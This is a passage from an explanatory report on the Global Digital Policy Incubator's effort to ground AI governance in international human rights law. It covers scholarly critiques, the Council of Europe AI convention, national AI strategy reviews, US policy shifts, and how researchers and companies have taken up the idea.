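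Smuha replies that countries from across the world agreed to the Universal Declaration through diplomacy, and that there are moral reasons to treat rights as universal even though governments often infringe them. The historical argument is weak, because most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule when forty-eight states voted for the Declaration in 1948. Independent governments in every region later chose to join the core treaties, which is better evidence of worldwide agreement.

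Smuha also leaves room for local differences. European judges often defer to national authorities who are closer to a case. Critics say this weakens rights, but she thinks it allows for nuance that a uniform rule would lose. Gray cites scholars who deny that human rights have a purely European history and who find their universal element in the struggles of colonized people. She criticizes Donahoe, Metzger and Smuha for valuing the consensus that rights seem to offer. She would rather people use rights to challenge authority, including a state's authority to deploy biometric surveillance at all.

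Donahoe and Metzger grant that perhaps no state fully complies with human rights standards. Uneven compliance doesn't refute a claim that the standards are legitimate, since people can accept a rule and still break it. But it limits how useful that legitimacy is. If a government accepts the right to privacy and watches its citizens anyway, its acceptance helps them only if a court, a voter or another state can use it against the government.

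### The Council of Europe's convention

A new treaty offers a partial test of the pragmatic argument. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

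The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a record kept by the Dutch government, listed 21 signatories to the convention in late October 2026. They included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Israel and Uruguay. Neither China nor any African state had signed. Only the EU had ratified, on May 15, 2026.

The convention was therefore not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, followed by a waiting period of at least three months. The EU is not a Council member, so its ratification counts toward the five but not the three. Even if the missing ratifications had arrived in early December 2026, the convention could not have taken effect before April 2027.

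This record supports Donahoe and Metzger's preference for law that states have already accepted. But two years is too soon to call the convention a failure, because the two Covenants adopted in 1966 did not enter into force until 1976.

The convention leaves states considerable freedom over private companies. Each party must address the risks from private actors that are not working for the state, but it chooses how, and the declarations so far differ:

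| Party | How it says it will treat private companies |
|---|---|
| Norway | It will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them |
| European Union | It will apply those principles and obligations through its AI Act, with other EU law contributing |
| Ukraine | It will take "other appropriate measures" |

Like the older treaties, the convention binds companies only indirectly, so a company's obligations will depend on the statute that implements it. Access Now objects that both the convention and the AI Act have so many exceptions that they "make a mockery" of claims to govern AI through rights. The convention therefore gives some support to the prediction that a new agreement would protect people less than the older treaties do, although those treaties are no stronger on companies.

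### Three regulators and three conditions

Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse doubts that any major power can make human rights effective for AI. In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, he sets three conditions that a regulator must meet together. It needs governance reach, meaning the practical ability to make rules for the main developers and enforce them. It needs technological power, meaning jurisdiction over much of the advanced AI industry. And it needs a commitment to rights that constrains both the state and the market. Risse argues that China, the United States and the EU each meet at most two of these conditions.

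China has reach and considerable technological power, but its data protection laws give way to "national security" and "social stability," which in practice means the interests of the Communist Party. Risse's gravest example is Xinjiang, where authorities have used facial recognition and risk scores to monitor and detain Uyghurs. AI development is most concentrated in the United States, which has no comprehensive federal privacy law. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded an order that had required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The EU is the most seriously committed to rights, but companies elsewhere build most of the leading models.

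Risse calls this a trilemma but acknowledges that a single regime could in principle meet all three conditions. The condition of technological power also seems too strict. A regulator can make demands of a foreign company that wants to sell in its market, as Germany did of Google. Risse accepts that the EU has this kind of influence, but thinks it is weakest over how developers train and design the most powerful systems, work that happens mostly out of the regulator's sight.

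The United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's advanced AI, have each declined to be bound by one of the two main treaties on which GDPi's case rests. China signed the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it, and the United States signed the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in 1977 but has never ratified it. The EU's member states belong to both Covenants, although the EU itself belongs to neither. Risse therefore overstates the agreement in arguing that only political will is missing because human rights law already exists and all three jurisdictions have ratified it.

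## How GDPi promoted the idea and what followed

GDPi cannot require governments or companies to adopt human rights standards for AI, so it relied on persuasion. It held conferences, reviewed governments' AI strategies and trained activists. In 2023 its director took a post in the US government. Governments and researchers have since used human rights law in their work on AI, while companies have used it much less. It is hard to tell how much of this GDPi caused.

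### A reconstructed theory of change

GDPi does not appear to have published a theory of change for AI, meaning an account of how it expects its work to lead, step by step, to the result it wants. The version below is a reconstruction from its event pages, its review of national strategies and Donahoe's comments on that review.

1. GDPi explains how existing rights apply to AI. On the page for its first AI conference, the Global Digital Policy Incubator's *Building Trust in AI* (2018), it said it aimed to lead this work as well as to reinforce existing law.
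2. It brings together the people who would have to act, such as company lawyers, engineers, diplomats and UN officials.
3. Governments make explicit commitments. Stanford HAI listed three that GDPi wanted in 2020: to analyze the human rights risks of AI across government and the private sector, to set up ways of reducing them, and to establish consequences and remedies when AI puts rights in jeopardy.
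4. The committed governments set an example and argue for human rights in international forums, which puts pressure on reluctant states.
5. Governments make sure that the assessments happen, and build institutions that can reduce the risks and provide a remedy.

GDPi can take the first two steps itself, but the other three depend on governments. A government can also easily appear to take the third step by mentioning human rights in a document and doing nothing more. Bradley and colleagues warned that some governments may use the language of rights to make a strategy look legitimate, with little desire to protect anyone.

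The fourth step looks weakest because it assumes that states care about criticism from other states. Donahoe said that authoritarian-leaning governments, led by China, would love to see the human rights framework "go into the dustbin of history." A good strategy from Denmark is unlikely to change what those governments do.

### Two conferences at Stanford

GDPi held its first conference on AI and human rights on June 11, 2018, with XPRIZE, a foundation that runs technology competitions. According to GDPi's *Human-Centered AI Program and Schedule* (2018), Donahoe opened the discussions by moderating a conversation between Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator and co-chair of OpenAI. In the afternoon, Amnesty International led a workshop on the Toronto Declaration, a statement on equality and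 non-discrimination in machine learning that Amnesty and Access Now had launched the month before.

The second conference took place on April 16, 2019, the month the *Journal of Democracy* published Donahoe and Metzger's article. Zeid's successor, Michelle Bachelet, spoke with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Salesforce, Microsoft, Google and Facebook then described their work on human rights.

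The Stanford Daily's *Conference focuses on responsible use of artificial intelligence, private sector practices* (2019) reports that Kathy Baxter, who worked on ethical AI at Salesforce, presented an industry survey at that session. In the survey, 90 percent of respondents had created ethical tools but only 57 percent used them. The article gives no sample size and does not define an ethical tool, so these figures are rough. They still suggest that companies find it easier to produce safeguards than to use them, and a human rights impact assessment could also go unused.

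Steve Crown, Microsoft's deputy general counsel for human rights, and Chloe Poynton, a founder of the consultancy Article One, acknowledged the limits of these assessments. Crown said a company has to keep revising an assessment after finishing the first version. Both said it was still unclear how to decide whether a company had caused a harm, contributed to it or only been linked to it. Under the Guiding Principles, the remedy depends on which of these applies.

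Poynton raised two harder problems. People may not know that AI has harmed them, for example if an algorithm never shows them a job advertisement. Even an accessible complaint procedure doesn't help them, because they don't know they have anything to complain about. She also said that impact assessments would not protect society from cumulative effects such as mass job loss through automation. Each employer could assess its own software and find little wrong with it, without anyone assessing the combined job losses.

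The conference closed with a panel on regulation and national strategies. The Global Digital Policy Incubator's *Human-Centered AI* (2019) lists speakers from the White House, the US Defense Department, Denmark, France, Australia and the Council of Europe. GDPi stood to gain from persuading them, but none represented the reluctant states. Most of the company speakers already worked on ethics, human rights or public policy. Baxter's advice to win over senior executives implies that such staff could not change their companies alone.

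GDPi also proposed a workshop for the 2019 Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy. The proposal, the Forum's *Human Rights in the Governance of AI* (2019), listed speakers from a government, an intergovernmental organization and civil society, and included a discussion of countries outside the highly industrialized world. One expected outcome was to promote "a standardized ethical model" for designing and deploying AI. The phrase is surprising because Donahoe and Metzger had just argued against relying on ethics, though they wanted to base the model on human rights law and the Guiding Principles.

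GDPi also ran a training program for activists, Tech Camp, with the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The program covered digital surveillance, disinformation and data protection. By September 2023 it had trained 86 people from 51 countries and awarded 13 grants, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Eileen Donahoe Appointed by White House as Inaugural Special Envoy* (2023). Tech Camp reached many more countries than the 2019 government panel did, but AI was at most one of the subjects it covered.

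### The review of national AI strategies

GDPi's most substantial work on AI after the article was a review of national AI strategies, produced with Global Partners Digital. Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, commissioned the review. The first edition came out in 2020 and the second in April 2021.

For the second edition, Bradley and colleagues read every strategy that a government had formally adopted before March 1, 2021, and that they could obtain in English. The strategies came from more than 30 states, plus two regional ones, one from the EU and one from the Nordic and Baltic countries. Bradley and colleagues left out Poland, Cyprus, Latvia and Indonesia because they had no translation. They also reviewed the literature and interviewed seven human rights defenders and experts on AI governance.

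The review assumed that human rights should be the foundation of a strategy, citing the four premises of the 2019 article. It therefore measures how far governments met GDPi's standard, but not whether people are better off in countries that meet it.

Most of the strategies mentioned human rights, but usually in passing, and few explained how the government would protect them. They were often specific about research funding and training AI specialists. The vast majority of countries that explicitly referred to human rights were in Europe, while East and Southeast Asian governments tended to write about ethics or "human-centric" AI.

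The review also recorded which particular rights each strategy mentioned:

| Right | Number of strategies | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 15 | Mostly European states, but also Australia, China, India, Qatar and South Korea |
| Equality or non-discrimination | 14 | Twelve European states, the EU and Australia |
| Effective remedy | 4 | Australia, Denmark, Malta and the Netherlands |
| Freedom of thought and expression, and access to information | 3 | France, the Netherlands and Russia |
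| Work | 2 | France and Russia |

Only four strategies mentioned remedy, and for Australia and Malta the reviewers had to consult a separate ethics document. This is the most damaging figure for GDPi's hopes, because the last step of its theory depends on governments providing a remedy.

These counts are weak evidence of how governments behave. Russia's strategy described protecting human rights as obligatory, yet Russia scored 20 out of 100 in the Freedom House index that the reviewers cited. Several interviewees suggested that some European governments may have said little about human rights because they took them for granted. The reviewers thought that even these governments should be explicit, since other countries might copy their documents.

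Denmark came closest to what GDPi wanted. Its strategy derived six principles, including self-determination and explainability, from human rights. It attached actions to these principles, such as setting up a data ethics council and clarifying who is legally responsible for AI. The Netherlands commissioned research on algorithmic decisions and on the privacy risks of facial recognition. India made specific commitments on privacy but none on algorithmic bias, although it acknowledged the risk.

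The reviewers recommended ways to turn general statements into duties. A government could, for example, make research funding depend on the outcome of a human rights impact assessment, or set human rights conditions when it buys AI. The reviewers also wanted governments to check whether existing courts and complaint bodies could handle cases involving AI, and to include human rights experts in the drafting. An assessment tool in the annex applied this advice to each of the thirteen elements they had found in national strategies, so that rights would not be confined to a chapter on ethics.

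The second edition repeated the first's main criticism, that most strategies showed "a lack of depth and specificity" about how governments should protect human rights. This does not show that governments had ignored the review, because the editions were less than a year apart and governments had adopted most of the strategies before the first one appeared.

### Donahoe at the State Department

Donahoe took leave from Stanford in September 2023 to become the State Department's first Special Envoy and Coordinator for Digital Freedom. She worked in its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy until December 2024.

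In July 2024 the bureau published the US State Department's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a guide for governments, companies and civil society groups. It gives three reasons for basing AI risk management on human rights: they apply universally, they are relevant to both governments and companies, and many AI risks concern them. These reasons closely match three of the 2019 article's four premises.

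The guide connects human rights due diligence to a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that many engineers already knew. That framework divides risk management into governing, mapping, measuring and managing, and the guide suggests human rights actions for each. For example, it suggests that before choosing an AI system, an organization should show that the system suits the task better than less risky alternatives, including ones without AI. It also suggests setting up an office that users can turn to if the system harms their rights. The guidance was far more practical than anything in the 2019 article, but it was not binding.

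Donahoe worked in the bureau that issued the guide and may well have influenced its text, but the idea for it did not depend on her. As Castro noted in *State Department Risks Overlooking Potential of AI For Human Rights*, President Biden had directed the department to produce it in his 2023 executive order on AI.

Reactions to the guide were mixed. Senators Welch and Durbin called it "a critical first step in protecting vulnerable populations" (*Letter from Senators Welch and Durbin on the Use of AI*, 2024). Wells thought it read as if the United States did not want to lead on AI and human rights (*A Critical Look at the State Department's Risk Management Profile*, 2024).

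The United States also acted through diplomacy. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a US-sponsored resolution that called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. That September the United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. For a short time, the US government was doing much of what GDPi had asked governments to do.

Human rights were still hard to apply to the police and security services. At a Stanford event in February 2024, which Donahoe attended as envoy, Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office said the UN had called for a pause in using AI where violations were most likely. She said AI seemed to be advancing fastest in those same areas, and lawmakers were creating exceptions for national security and law enforcement. "We've yet to make progress on that front," she added, according to Stanford HAI's *Where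 Generative AI Meets Human Rights* (2024).

Most of the US commitment ended after the change of government. The State Department moved the guide to an archive of pages from 2021 to 2025, which it does not update, and President Trump also rescinded the order that produced the guide. Archiving is routine after an election, so it doesn't by itself prove that the new administration rejected the guide. In February 2026 the United States formally notified the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, that it was withdrawing (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026). Donahoe had earlier served on the coalition's advisory network.

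GDPi's theory gives great weight to explicit government commitments, but the United States dropped its own almost as easily as Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance. The US signature on the Council of Europe convention has lasted longer, although the United States has not ratified it.

### Uptake by researchers and companies

Chatham House judged in 2023 that people working on AI governance had, with some exceptions, overlooked human rights. Many sets of AI principles did not mention human rights, and only about 15 percent of those that did used them as a framework. The exceptions were mainly the EU, with its draft AI Act, and international bodies such as the UN and the Council of Europe.

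Chatham House's explanation was partly that academics and civil society groups discussed human rights separately from the companies and public bodies that made decisions about AI. GDPi used its conferences to try to bring these groups together. Chatham House also blamed misconceptions, such as the belief that human rights concern only governments or require expensive legal advice.

Researchers have since begun to design tests of AI models based on human rights. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) proposes a method based on the UN Guiding Principles. An evaluator identifies tasks in which a model could plausibly harm someone's rights, designs ways to measure the risk, and then analyzes the effects across different uses. The measurements cover how severe the harm would be, how many people it could affect, whether anyone could remedy it, and how likely it is.

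Suppose asylum seekers ask a chatbot about the deadline for an appeal. A low error rate that would not matter for questions about library opening hours would matter here, because a wrong answer could lead to deportation, which is severe and hard to reverse. An ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish between the two cases, but the Guiding Principles give evaluators a reason to do so. The method covers only a model's outputs, so it leaves out harms in the supply chain.

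In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 1,152 artificial scenarios in eight languages, covering 24 articles of the Universal Declaration. The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political rights. They also endorsed limits more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Romanian, and changes to the prompt could easily change their answers.

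The differences between languages are concerning, because a person's rights should not depend on the language of the question. The overall rate at which models accept limits on rights is harder to interpret, since human rights law permits many limits. The models' ratings on a scale also differed from their open-ended answers, so a single score could be misleading.

Two more projects followed in 2026, *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* and *UDHRBench*. *UDHRBench* cites the EU AI Act, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the Council of Europe convention as reasons to test models against human rights. Laws and international standards created demand for this technical work, roughly as GDPi had hoped.

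Companies show much less sign of adopting the idea. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) found that firms were sidelining human rights in AI governance. The study used public information from nearly 3,000 companies in 11 sectors, and 72 percent of them did not report any impact assessment of AI, according to Thomson Reuters.

Summaries of the study disagree about how many companies assess human rights in particular. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report* gives 7 percent of all companies, or about 210. Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice* gives 7 percent of the companies that report any assessment, or about 60. The practice is rare by either count. Altiorem also reports that 2.3 percent of companies showed evidence of an internal complaints procedure for AI.

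The study counts what companies disclose, and some may do more than they publish. Many of the firms also use AI rather than develop it. But results for the technology industry are no better. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which assesses companies' social performance, examined 200 influential digital technology companies and found that none gave evidence of comprehensive human rights impact assessments covering its AI systems. It also found that the companies that reported assessments rarely disclosed their scope or results. Donahoe and Metzger held up Microsoft's assessments as a model in 2019, but the industry has not visibly followed it.

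### GDPi's share in the spread of the idea

Several others made the same case before GDPi or at the same time. In August 2018, eight months before Donahoe and Metzger's article, David Kaye, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, told the General Assembly that AI must be consistent with states' human rights obligations and companies' responsibilities. Mark Latonero of the research institute Data & Society published a report called *Governing Artificial Intelligence: Upholding Human Rights* that year, and took part in the Toronto Declaration workshop at Stanford. The Declaration came from Amnesty and Access Now.

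ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, published *Governance with teeth* (2019) in the same month as the article. The group asked companies to commit to the Guiding Principles and states to base their AI strategies on human rights. Its paper also offered better evidence against ethics codes than Donahoe and Metzger did. In one experiment it cited, telling software engineers to consider a professional code of ethics had no observed effect on their work. The result is also a problem for human rights advocates, since engineers might ignore the Universal Declaration just as easily if nobody checked what they built.

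UN bodies continued to develop the argument. The UN human rights office's B-Tech project, which applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies, later took up generative AI. A report to the Human Rights Council (United Nations, 2024) set out how human rights law applies to racial discrimination by AI. The UN had its own mandate and expertise for this work and would very probably have done it without GDPi.

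GDPi's influence is easiest to trace in scholarship, where Smuha, Gray, and Bajgar and Horenovsky discussed or built on the 2019 article, and in the review of national strategies, which gave advocates a detailed record of what governments had promised. Its conferences also brought two successive UN human rights chiefs together with leaders of companies that would become central to AI. It is unknown whether those conversations changed any decisions at OpenAI or Microsoft. There does not seem to be a documented case of a government revising its strategy in response to the review, or of a company changing a product after an assessment GDPi had encouraged, either of which would be good evidence of a direct effect.
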